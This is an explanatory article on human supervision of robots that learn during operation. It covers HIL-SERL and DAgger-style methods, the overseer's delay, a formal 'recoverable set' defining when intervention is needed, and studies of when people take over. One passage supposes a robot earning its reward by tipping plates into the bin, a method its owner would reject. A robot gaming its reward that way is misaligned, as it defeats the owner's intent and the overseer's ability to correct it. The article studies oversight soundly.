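# Human supervision of robots that learn in real time

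## Robots that learn while a person watches

In human supervision of learning robots, a person called the overseer watches a robot that keeps changing its behaviour as it works, and is ready to take over. An intervention is any override of the robot's action during operation, such as stopping the robot, blocking a movement or steering by hand. Engineers use this arrangement to train robot arms and vehicles on real hardware, where a bad move can break something. It works only if the overseer can tell when to intervene and can act before the harm happens. Both get harder as robots become faster, more numerous and more difficult to judge.

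### Policies, rewards and values

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to push a RAM card (a stick of computer memory) into its slot on a motherboard. The arm's **policy** is the rule that turns what it senses into its next action. Here, the policy is a neural network that takes in pictures from two wrist cameras and readings of position, speed and contact force. Ten times a second, it outputs a small shift and rotation of the gripper. Each movement is sampled from a probability distribution, so the arm tries slightly different things from one attempt to the next.

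**Reward** is the number that scores what happened. The arm receives 1 when the card is fully in the slot and 0 at every other moment. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

$$E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r$ the reward and $\gamma$ a discount factor, 0.97 for this task. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, late success is worth less than early success. At ten steps a second, finishing in 4.8 seconds earns about three times as much as finishing in 8.3. Training therefore pushes the robot to speed up, which is awkward for anyone trying to keep an eye on it.

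A **value function**, or critic, is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state or an action. When the card is just above the slot, a straight push down should get a high value and a sideways push a low one. The critic learns by comparing its estimate at one step with the reward received plus its discounted estimate for the next step. Luo and colleagues also used the critic to map where precision matters, by adding small random changes to the arm's action and measuring how much the estimated value varied. They call a state critical when the value varies widely, which means a slightly different action would usually do much worse.

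**Imitation learning** trains a policy to copy a person, without using a reward. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) began training a self-driving test car this way, using 10,000 recorded examples of a human driver's actions. The simplest version, called behavioural cloning, only fits a network to recordings. **Reinforcement learning** works by trial and error. The arm tries an action, receives a reward or doesn't, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated value. The robot can end up better than its human teacher, but it can also fail to learn the task, because an arm moving at random may never seat the card. Luo and colleagues tried reinforcement learning without human help on three tasks, and the success rate was 0% on each.

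**Online learning** means updating the policy during operation, using the robot's own latest experience. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a two-armed robot that practises inserting screwdriver bits or folding towels. Improved versions of its policy take over during the same session, which lasts less than an hour. The robot therefore changes while a person is supervising it. If the overseer has noticed that one arm tends to tilt objects to the left, that habit may soon disappear and a new one may appear.

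### Why people step in

People intervene in a robot's learning both for safety and to provide training data. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses the weakness of imitation learning that makes this data useful. A policy that copies an expert has been trained only on the situations that experts get into. After its first mistake, it may be in a situation no expert ever reached, where it is likely to make another. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can be as high as $T^2\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, one would expect a single mistake if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes, but in the worst case the policy errs at all 100 steps.

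Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), runs the learner's current policy and has an expert supply the correct action for each state it reaches. The next policy then trains on all the labels gathered so far. They tested DAgger on a kart-racing video game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A policy trained only to copy human driving did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all similar and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which collected one lap of labels per round, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

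DAgger's guarantee depends on how easily the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, which matters for supervision generally. The extra cost grows with $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error on states the learner visits and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. $u$ is small when the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as $T$ when a mistake is irreparable, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain copying.

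DAgger suits people badly, as Kelly and colleagues point out. It lets a half-trained policy drive a real car. In its simplest form, the learner does all the driving, and the human labeller turns a steering wheel that has no effect. In other versions, a weighted random choice at each time step gives control to either the human or the learner. Drivers experience this switching as lag in the controls, and they adapt or overcorrect, which spoils the labels.

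In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the expert decides when to take and return control. The policy drives until the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe region. The expert then takes uninterrupted control, steers back to safety, and hands the car back. The system records only these recovery actions as new training data. On the test car, the expert took over by turning the steering wheel and returned control by pressing a button. The obstacles were simulated, and a separate safety driver sat in the vehicle. The resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road, while the DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the behavioural-cloning policy had one collision and six departures. The test involved very little driving, and Kelly and colleagues treat the results as a hint that the method deserves more real-world testing. Their simulations, which allowed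 more runs, also favoured HG-DAgger. They add in a footnote that the method is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations.

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) call a scheme "human-gated" if the person decides when to intervene. In a robot-gated scheme, such as their own, the robot's software determines when to call the person. They object to human gating because somebody has to watch all the time, which is a heavy burden with one robot and impractical with many. They also doubt that people can reliably judge when a robot needs help.

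### One training session

The system that Luo and colleagues built for the memory card is HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning). It is human-gated and remains a standard baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, compares a newer method with both HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger.

Before the robot starts learning, the operator drives its arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that steers in three dimensions, and clicks a button whenever the card is properly in place. About five minutes of this typically yields 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The team uses these to train a reward classifier, a network that classifies camera images as success or failure. It was right 97% of the time on the RAM task. From then on, the classifier supplies the reward instead of the person. The operator also records 20 complete demonstrations.

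Then the policy starts to run. A scripted motion puts the arm at a slightly different starting point each time, and the arm has up to ten seconds to insert the card. The operator watches and can move the SpaceMouse to replace the policy's action, sometimes several times in one attempt. The software stores experience in two buffers. The demo buffer starts with the 20 demonstrations, and the RL buffer collects what happens live. Interventions go into both, while the policy's own steps go only into the RL buffer. The learning process draws half of every training batch from each buffer. Because the demo buffer is much smaller, the learning process replays a second of human correction far more often than a second of robot practice.

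Luo and colleagues say the operator should step in when the robot is heading into an undesirable or unrecoverable state, or when it is stuck somewhere that it would take a long time to leave unaided. They found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They also warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success in long interventions, because this inflates the value function early in training and can make learning unstable.

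Guidance differs on when to intervene. Luo and colleagues intervene most at the beginning, and they explain on the HIL-SERL project page that this shows the robot solutions from various states and keeps it from undesirable behaviour. The documentation for the version of HIL-SERL in LeRobot, a robot-learning software library, advises leaving the policy alone for the first few episodes and then correcting dangerous or unproductive behaviour.

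The RAM policy took 1.5 hours to train, including resets and pauses. Its 32,000 control steps amount to about 53 minutes of movement. It succeeded in all 100 test trials, averaging 4.8 seconds. A policy trained with HG-DAgger on the same number of episodes, with roughly as many interventions per episode, succeeded 29 times and averaged 8.3 seconds. HIL-SERL also reached 100% success on every other task, including fitting a car dashboard and assembling an IKEA shelf, while the imitation baselines averaged 49.7%. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, but threading a timing belt took six. However, the team varied the arms' starting positions by at most 8 centimetres in each direction and did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings.

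With HIL-SERL, the intervention rate, meaning the share of time steps in which the operator was in control, fell during training and eventually reached 0%. Early interventions were long, and later ones were brief nudges. With HG-DAgger, the rate showed no consistent decline. A falling rate can mean that the robot is improving, but the rate also falls if the operator becomes more willing to leave the robot alone, and operators using HIL-SERL are instructed to intervene less as the policy improves. For HIL-SERL, the test trials establish whether the robot itself improved. Gu and colleagues saw a similar decline and state that it does not measure how well the robot performs by itself.

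To test how much the live corrections contributed, Luo and colleagues reran three tasks with 200 demonstrations and no corrections. Success dropped to 48% on the RAM card task and to zero on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100% on the third, flipping an object in a pan. Flipping is a quick, largely pre-planned motion, and the team considered such motions hard to correct midway.

### Three clocks

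The **control cycle** is the time between one action and the next. In the RAM task, the policy acts every tenth of a second, so the arm begins another action before a person can react to the last one. A lower-level controller runs 1,000 times a second and caps the force the arm can apply. This cap protects the motherboard from sudden bad actions that happen too fast for a person to stop.

An **episode** is one attempt at the task, from reset to success or timeout. An intervention can rescue the attempt only if it happens within the episode. A ten-second episode leaves time for several interventions. The shortest episodes in HIL-SERL lasted at most two seconds, in a task where the arm cracks a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower. Luo and colleagues judged live correction impractical for this task and used none. Instead, the person recorded 30 demonstrations beforehand and marked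 each attempt as a success or failure afterward.

A **policy update** happens when a new version of the network reaches the robot. Luo and colleagues say only that this happens periodically. LeRobot's implementation defaults to every four seconds. Gu and colleagues release a new version after every five successful episodes and swap it in only between episodes, so each episode uses a single policy.

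| | Control cycle | Episode | Policy update |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAM insertion, Luo and colleagues | 0.1 s | up to 10 s | periodic, no figure given |
| Default settings, LeRobot | 0.1 s | up to 20 s | every 4 s |
| Screwdriver-bit insertion, Gu and colleagues | 0.03 s | about 32 s on average | every 5 successful episodes |

Overseers can see the robot move and make attempts, but they can't see the learner update the policy. At LeRobot's default settings, the learner can send out five new versions of the policy during one full-length attempt, and overseers can't notice a change until the arm behaves differently. Overseers also spend most of their time waiting. In the bit-insertion session, the successful episodes came to 21.6 minutes of robot motion, and the person was in control for about 48 seconds of it, or 3.69%.

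### Wiener's two problems

The difficulty is older than these robots. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described checkers-playing machines that could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Tricks that had once defeated the machines might no longer work. Wiener rejected the common belief that people can always intervene in what they build. He had two reasons, which are easy to confuse.

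Speed is one limit on human supervision. Norbert Wiener wrote that human control of machines may fail "by the very slowness of our human actions". His example is a driver who sees a wall and knows to brake, but whose car hits it before the brakes take effect.

People who have the power to change a machine's course also need enough information to know when to use it. Wiener compares the lack of this information to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand because they cannot sense where their body is or whether it is about to fall. Similarly, a working stop button does not help an overseer who has no idea that anything is wrong.

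Wiener's version of the sorcerer's apprentice falls somewhere in between. A boy enchants a broom to carry water, and it threatens to drown him. Wiener imagines that the boy has to search his master's library for the counter-spell and drowns before he finds it. Wiener uses the story to illustrate not knowing when to turn a machine off, but the boy knows that the broom should stop. He doesn't know how to stop it, and finding out takes too long.

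Speed and missing information can also combine, as when an action is so fast and irrevocable that people do not have the data to intervene until it is over. Wiener argued that people in that situation had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. Missing information can also be ruinous when events move slowly. Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may go bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner had enough time to act but did not know how many bottles were unsold.

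## What it means for an intervention to be needed

Judging whether an overseer stepped in at the right moment requires a definition of the right moment that doesn't depend on what the overseer did. HIL-SERL's guidance treats both stuck robots and unrecoverable states as reasons to step in, but they differ in urgency, because a slow reaction wastes some time when the robot is stuck and is useless when the state is unrecoverable.

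### Grounds for stepping in

The most pressing reason to intervene is imminent harm. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) calls an action catastrophic if the overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go slowly, but it must never hit a pedestrian.

Unproductive behaviour is safe but makes no progress on the task. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one cause, in which the critic's estimates go wrong and the policy keeps moving the arm away from the object it is supposed to reach. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) measure progress as $V(s_t)-V(s_{t-k})$, the rise in estimated value over the last $k$ steps. In their model of a human overseer, a takeover becomes likely when this number falls below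 a threshold.

An action can also be merely worse than the best one. *RLIF* (2023) simulates an expert who intervenes, with some fixed probability, whenever the expert's own action would be better than the robot's by more than a set gap. A smaller gap makes the expert correct slighter imperfections, and with a gap near zero, the expert ends up in control most of the time. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) note that a policy that is optimal everywhere requires asking the expert everywhere, so they settle for one that is good enough. Their expert lets a rally car drive until it starts to skid off the track, and the learning algorithm treats whatever the expert let pass as acceptable.

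### Why error cannot be the signal

The size of a robot's error can't define when an intervention is needed if the robot learns by trial and error. As Saunders and colleagues point out, such a robot has no reason to avoid a bad action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Early in training, an overseer who responded to every error would therefore be in control almost all the time. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models the human decision to take over as an error crossing a threshold, which may still be a good description of when some overseers intervene.

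The size of an error is also a poor predictor of its consequences. If the arm in the memory-card task jerks sideways in empty space, the error is large but does no damage. An arm that moves a few centimetres too far near the edge of a table can break a glass.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the usual guarantees in learning theory tolerate mistakes. These guarantees concern regret, the gap between the learner's performance and that of a better policy, and require the average regret per step to shrink to zero. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million meets this standard, even though its total number of mistakes keeps growing. The standard is acceptable if every mistake is recoverable.

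If some mistakes are irreparable, a robot has to avoid them at every step. Plaut and colleagues write $\mu_t$ for the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet, so the probability of getting through $T$ steps is $\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$. With $\mu_t = 0.999$ throughout, a robot that takes ten actions a second has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, which take 100 seconds.

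### The recoverable set

A better definition starts from the states a robot can be in. Let $K$ be the set of harmful states, such as those with a broken glass on the floor. Let $d$ be the overseer's delay, the time needed to notice, decide and take control. The **recoverable set** $R_d$ contains every state from which the robot can follow its current policy for another $d$ seconds, the overseer can then take over, and no harm follows:

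$$R_d=\{x:\ \phi_\pi(t;x)\notin K\ \text{for}\ 0\le t\le d,\ \text{and}\ \phi_h(t;\phi_\pi(d;x))\notin K\ \text{for all}\ t\ge 0\}.$$

Here $\phi_\pi(t;x)$ is the state the robot reaches from $x$ after $t$ seconds under its policy $\pi$, and $\phi_h$ is the state it reaches when the overseer steers. Since the policy samples its actions, both conditions should hold with high probability, or for every action the policy might plausibly take. **An intervention is needed when the current policy is about to take the robot out of $R_d$.** On a path that ends in harm, this happens $d$ seconds before the point of no return, the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent the harm.

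Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the example of a car heading straight for a wall. At speed $v$ and with maximum braking $a$, the car needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. A driver with a delay of $d$ seconds covers another $vd$ before braking begins, so the car is in the recoverable set only if its distance $D$ from the wall satisfies

$$D\ \ge\ vd+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

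A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver can save it.

Outside the recoverable set, the overseer can no longer guarantee a rescue. The policy might still brake by itself, but avoiding harm then depends on a policy that samples its actions and may have changed a few seconds ago. The definition is therefore cautious, and it will count some interventions as needed even though the robot would have been fine if left alone.

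Control theorists have worked with sets like this for a long time. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, where the system is breaking no safety rule at the moment, from a safe set, where it will go on breaking none under a given controller. The largest safe set that any controller could achieve is the viability kernel. Everything in the constraint set but outside the kernel is doomed, like the car two feet from the wall. Reachability analysis computes this boundary with a value function. In the version that *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses, it is

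$$V(x)=\sup_{\pi}\ \inf_{t\ge 0}\ l(x_t),$$

where $l$ is a margin that turns negative on failure. One looks for the policy whose worst future moment is least bad, and if even that moment is a failure, then $V(x)<0$.

The viability kernel assumes the best possible controller and no delay. $R_d$ replaces that controller with a particular person who takes time to act, so it can be no larger than the kernel. The most similar idea in engineering is the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module hands control from an unverified controller to a simple, verified one. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains that a state is recoverable if the verified controller can keep the system safe from then on. A common design switches early, by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and the length of a timestep. A human overseer needs the same kind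 of margin, but for a delay much longer than a timestep.

### The overseer is part of the definition

A robot in a given state may need an intervention from one overseer but not yet from another. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 flight over Arizona in 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a hard turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, radioed orders to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. He knew what was wrong but could act only through the student, who was unconscious. At about the time of the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could wait that long because it controlled the aircraft directly and with almost no delay.

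Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, studied a neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The network provably prevents near-collisions if pilots comply at once and accelerate within set limits. The guarantee fails if pilots may take up to three seconds to respond. A pilot told to descend may keep climbing past the other aircraft's altitude. The network then advises climbing, but the pilot follows the old advice and descends into danger. Even without any delay, the guarantee fails if pilots may accelerate at up to half of $g$, which exceeds the set limits.

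The definition accounts for the overseer's skill through $\phi_h$, the path the robot takes under their control. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to push a T-shaped block into place, and an unskilled one needed 125. A less skilled operator needs more room to rescue the robot, and so has to start earlier. DAgger's guarantee depends on the expert's skill in the same way, but it assumes no delay.

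Overseers act on their own idea of the recoverable set, which may be wrong. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee et al., 2018), 12 people supervised simulated vehicles that detected and avoided obstacles 80% of the time, and had to remove any obstacle a vehicle failed to detect. When the vehicles swerved at the last safe moment, participants removed an average of 12.5 obstacles per trial that the vehicles would have avoided anyway. This fell to 7.3 when the vehicles turned at the distance where that participant had previously tended to intervene. Turning at that distance looked safer to participants, although the vehicles were equally safe around detected obstacles in both conditions.

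### Harms with distant causes, and harms that last

Saunders and colleagues, who had a person block dangerous moves in Atari games, call a catastrophe **locally avoidable** if a last-moment correction can prevent it. In their version of Pong, the paddle must stay out of a zone at the bottom of the screen, and it can always turn back just before entering. Losing a point is often **non-local**, because the decisive error came hundreds of frames earlier and it is too late to save the point once the ball is close.

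The definition of need covers both kinds of harm, but they require very different things of the overseer. When a harm is locally avoidable, the edge of the recoverable set lies close to the harm, and someone who can recognise a looming collision will know when to act. A drone, by contrast, can leave its recoverable set when its remaining charge no longer covers the flight home and then fly perfectly for another ten minutes, so an overseer who watches only the flying will intervene too late. The state therefore has to include more than position and speed. Hobbs and colleagues include remaining fuel in the state in one of their spacecraft examples.

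A robot can need human help even when it has done no lasting harm. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm for avoiding **irreversible** states, which it defines as states from which the robot cannot get back to where it normally starts. An arm that pushes a block off the table is in an irreversible state because it can't reach the floor. A person can pick the block up in a few seconds, so a state that is irreversible for the robot isn't necessarily harmful. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) groups objects knocked out of reach with spilled water and broken glass because all of them require human help. Plaut and colleagues reserve the word "catastrophe" for irreparable harm.

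In practice, an overseer has to decide what to put in $K$. Broken glass belongs there, but a dropped wooden block probably doesn't if putting it back takes less work than guarding against every drop. Putting it back is a reset after the event, and the robot may have learned something from the drop.

### Three cases

Suppose an arm carries a glass towards the edge of a table at 0.2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. A glass held beyond the edge is not yet a harm, but the policy can open the gripper within a single control step, which is faster than any person can react. The arm must therefore stop before the edge unless the overseer has good reason to trust the grip. Braking takes 2 centimetres, so an overseer with a delay of half a second must start reacting when the glass is 12 centimetres from the edge, and one with a delay of two seconds must start at 42 centimetres.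 If the robot's job is to set the glass down 20 centimetres from the edge, the slower overseer has to interrupt it even though it may be doing the task correctly.

Suppose a robot trying to insert a plug misses the socket, shifts a little and misses again. An expert would do better at every step, so an overseer who corrects any inferior action would take over immediately. But if a force limit protects the pins, the robot can't reach a harmful state, and no intervention is needed to prevent harm. The overseer may still help if the robot stops making progress, and can take time to decide. Luo and colleagues attribute the robustness of their policies partly to reinforcement learning's ability to correct its own errors, and a robot can practise correcting errors only after making some.

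A robot can earn its reward by a method its owner would reject, such as clearing a table by tipping the plates into the bin. If $K$ contains only injuries and damage to the robot, the policy never comes near the edge of the recoverable set, so by that standard no intervention is needed. That answer is wrong because $K$ is incomplete, and a calculation from the robot's physics cannot complete it, since the physics does not include the owner's wishes. Saunders and colleagues leave the choice of what $K$ contains to the overseer. In Space Invaders they ruled out shooting one's own defensive barriers, although firing through a slit in them can be a sensible strategy. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a safety filter, which is software that overrides unsafe actions, and lets the user supply an image of a situation to avoid while the robot is running. Neither approach helps with a method that nobody thought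 to forbid until the robot used it.

The overseer also has to distinguish a method they would reject from one they wouldn't have chosen. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that human corrections often differed from what the robot's final policy did in the same states, although both usually succeeded. A reward for finishing the task allows several solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. An overseer who corrects a grasp only because it is unfamiliar is teaching the robot their own preference.

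### Can anyone compute the set?

Nobody can compute $R_d$ exactly for a neural network that takes in camera images and changes every few seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer computed bounds for their aircraft adviser, but its networks had only three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 units each. They divided the possible situations into 3.65 million cells and checked what the networks could advise in each. This took 175 hours of processor time, or about a week on one processor, while LeRobot's default settings replace the policy every four seconds.

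However, an overseer only has to check whether the present state is in the set, not compute the whole set. Hobbs and colleagues explain that one can do this by simulating the recovery manoeuvre from that state and seeing whether it ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill. The manoeuvre can be simple even when the policy is not. The policy matters only for the $d$ seconds before the takeover, and for that period one can assume the worst that the motors allow. This assumption gives a smaller set than the true one, but the set stays valid when the policy changes. The simulation also requires a decent model of the surroundings, which is easier to get for a car and a wall than for an arm folding a towel.

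Where no such model exists, researchers train networks to estimate how close a robot is to inevitable failure. These networks filter the robot's actions using a compressed representation of the camera images. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), such filters can accept an action that leads to failure. If a safe and an unsafe state look the same after compression, the filter cannot tell them apart, so a filter tuned to let few failures through will block the safe state too. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter that kept a robot arm from spilling a bag's contents also kept it from lifting the bag.

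So the recoverable set is mostly a standard for judging overseers and alarms, and a machine can only sometimes calculate it during operation. Without this standard, we could not tell whether an overseer who intervened twice as often as another was more careful or merely more nervous.

### The cost of stepping in too early

If it is so hard to find the edge of the set, why not intervene well before it? The main objection is that the robot then loses experience it needs. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* reports that operators who step in at every minor mistake slow training down and make the policy overly reliant on help. This is an observation from practice, without a controlled comparison, but the researchers took it seriously enough to write a procedure for their operators:

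- Complete the task by hand in the first three to five episodes.
- After that, when the robot strays badly, leave it alone until the episode times out.
- If it strays badly twice at the same place, intervene in the next episode at the point where the deviation began.
- After five failed episodes in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

They admit that nobody can follow these rules strictly. The rules also depend on safety boundaries around the robot, because leaving it alone until the timeout would be reckless without them.

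Rescues can also distort the critic's value estimates. *ReF-HIL* notes that a success brought about by a person can raise the estimated value of the robot's mistakes just before it. With the discount factor of 0.97 from the memory-card task, a mistake that a person turns into success 20 steps later can receive a value of about 0.54, whereas failure would have given it a value of zero.

These drawbacks are reasons not to intervene merely because an action is inferior. They matter much less for interventions at the edge of the recoverable set, because the robot can still make mistakes freely inside it. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that a robot doesn't need to experience disaster in order to learn. Their software hands control to a recovery policy only when it predicts a failure within the next few steps. During training on real robots, this cut the failures that required human help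 by 73.1%, and task performance rose by 11.3% on average. However, their robots began with policies already trained on demonstrations, so they had less to discover by trial and error than a robot with no prior training.

The overseer's delay limits what the robot can safely learn, even if every intervention comes exactly on time. In the example of the glass, a delay of two seconds instead of half a second puts another 30 centimetres of table off limits at that speed, and the robot gets no practice there on its own.

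## What overseers notice, and when they step in

An overseer's screen doesn't show where the recoverable set ends, so people have to judge by what the robot appears to be doing. Teegavarapu and colleagues provide the most detailed record of what makes them take over. In their study, eight people, all familiar with steering robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks with HIL-SERL. They watched one camera view of the workspace and another of the gripper, and took over with a SpaceMouse. The 24 training runs included about 2,000 attempts and about 200,000 time steps.

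### Stalls and setbacks

The team needed a measure of how the robot was doing that was independent of the participants' opinions. For each task, they trained a separate reference policy until it performed well, then used its value function $V^*(s)$. Because the only reward comes at the end of the task, $V^*(s)$ is roughly $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $n$ is the number of steps the reference policy would need to finish from state $s$. The value is about 0.80 at 22 steps from finishing and 0.64 at 44 steps.

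Before people took over, the robot's recent progress, as measured by value, tended to level off or drop, unlike when they didn't take over. This held for every participant and every task. The robot's action fell short of the best available one by nearly the same amount in both cases, whereas the shortfall should be larger before takeovers if people react to bad actions.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a model of when a person takes over, with progress measured as the rise in value over the last $k$ steps:

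$$p_t=V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k}).$$

If $p_t$ is below a threshold $\delta$, progress counts as poor, and the person takes over with probability $\alpha$. Otherwise, they take over with probability $\beta$, which allows for takeovers with other causes. The team fitted one set of values to all participants and tasks: $k=9$, $\delta=-0.158$, $\alpha=0.599$ and $\beta=0.377$.

The threshold $\delta$ is negative, so a robot that stands still, with a progress of zero, stays above it. Even a robot that moves the wrong way for nine steps loses at most about 0.09 in value, if the approximation above holds. Crossing the threshold takes a larger setback, such as dropping the object it was carrying and going from 22 steps away to 44. The researchers describe people reacting to stalls, but that is a loose description of what the fitted model responds to.

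The model is poor at predicting individual takeovers. On held-out data, 17.5% of the steps it flagged were real interventions, and it caught 60.6% of all interventions. Flagging steps at random, as often as people really intervened, scored 8.4% on both measures. A rule based on the quality of the current action scored 11.4% and 44.9%. Progress is about twice as good as chance at picking the moment, and the current action is a weak cue, though better than chance. The scoring is strict and counts a flag one step before the takeover as an error.

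The progress model does better as a simulated overseer, which researchers often use to test learning algorithms because real overseers are slow and expensive. When four people supervised robots trained with six different algorithms, the model ranked the algorithms' final success rates in the same order as the human supervision did. Simulated overseers that reacted to single actions, or took over at random, matched the human results less closely.

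The study's protocol may have produced part of its main finding. The researchers asked participants to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making insufficient progress, so people who waited for insufficient progress may simply have been following instructions.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed a larger set of corrections in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*. Each of 120 people spent an hour beside a real robot arm that put shaped blocks into matching coloured holes, and could push it by hand at any time. The arm sometimes aimed for the wrong hole, or slightly beside the right one. Participants believed it was learning from them, but it followed paths planned in advance.

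A network given seven features of the motion predicted the timing of corrections better than one given only the motion's efficiency. Wang and colleagues conclude that people respond to the history of a motion as well as to its current state. However, both networks were given the history, so the comparison is better evidence that people use several cues at once. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved the predictions, while leaving out the arm's direction made some of them worse. This is some evidence against progress being a universal cue. But this arm moved smoothly and rarely got stuck, so its direction may have been the best clue available.

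### What the models had assumed

Robots that learn from interventions need assumptions about what an intervention means, and older methods made simpler ones. Expert Intervention Learning, which Spencer and colleagues tried on a rally car, assumes that whenever the expert leaves the car alone, its state and action are good enough, and it constrains the value function to rate them that way. It treats the state just before a takeover as bad, and the expert's steering as a near-optimal way back. The car learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about a minute of expert driving.

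The weak point is the assumption that people approve of what the robot is doing whenever they leave it alone. If they take over only after the robot's situation has worsened, they have already let the actions that worsened it pass. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* reports this problem in its own data collection. The expert sometimes saw the simulated vehicle slowly making a mistake and waited to see whether it would recover. At other times the expert did not react in time, and some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. The paper's method searches a longer stretch before each takeover for the actions at fault, and the expert estimates afterwards how late the takeover was.

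The progress model's low precision supports this. Participants did nothing at more than four in five of the steps it flagged. Some of them were probably about to take over, and some flags were surely wrong. Still, a robot that treats every moment without intervention as approval will learn that many of its setbacks are acceptable. Several seconds without intervention from an attentive person should be stronger evidence of approval than a tenth of a second, but a person who does nothing may equally be waiting, distracted or unsure.

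Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, model the decision as a comparison between what the person would do and what they expect the robot to do:

$$\Pr(\text{takeover}\mid s,a)=\Phi\big(Q(s,a)-E_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a')]-c\big).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of the action $a$ that the person would take in state $s$. $\hat\pi$ is the person's mental picture of the robot's policy, so the second term is the value they expect from the robot. $c$ is the effort of taking over. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability, making this a probit model.

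Their example is a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the person's own action is worth 2 and taking over subtracts 1 from that value. If the jar is glass and the person expects the robot's action to be worth −1, the probability of a takeover is $\Phi(2)$, or 98%. If the jar is plastic and the person expects the robot's action to be worth 1, the probability is $\Phi(0)$, or 50%.

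MILE assumes that the probability of a takeover depends only on the current state, not on what the robot did to get there. The finding about progress contradicts this, and Korkmaz and Bıyık note that people wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking control, which their model leaves out. In their study of ten people supervising a real arm, MILE predicted takeovers better than a model that never predicted one and a neural network trained on earlier rounds, but neither of these was built around the robot's recent progress. MILE can, however, represent the difference between glass and plastic, whereas the progress model uses only how close the robot is to finishing its task.

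The new data most directly contradict the simplest assumption, which is that one bad action triggers the takeover. The simulated expert in *RLIF* works this way, and recent methods still use the assumption. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) records whatever the robot was about to do at the moment of an override as a rejected action, and trains the policy to move away from it. If the person was reacting to the previous second, the rejected action may have been a good one, such as the start of a recovery. As a partial safeguard, the method trains the policy less strongly against that action when the critic rates the human's action no higher than the policy's own.

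### One failure, many moments

Even a correct theory of what people notice would not predict exactly when they step in. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched every video five times and marked when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames (a third of a second) between viewings of the same video. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 100 frames (3.3 seconds), enough time for an arm that acts ten times a second to take 33 actions.

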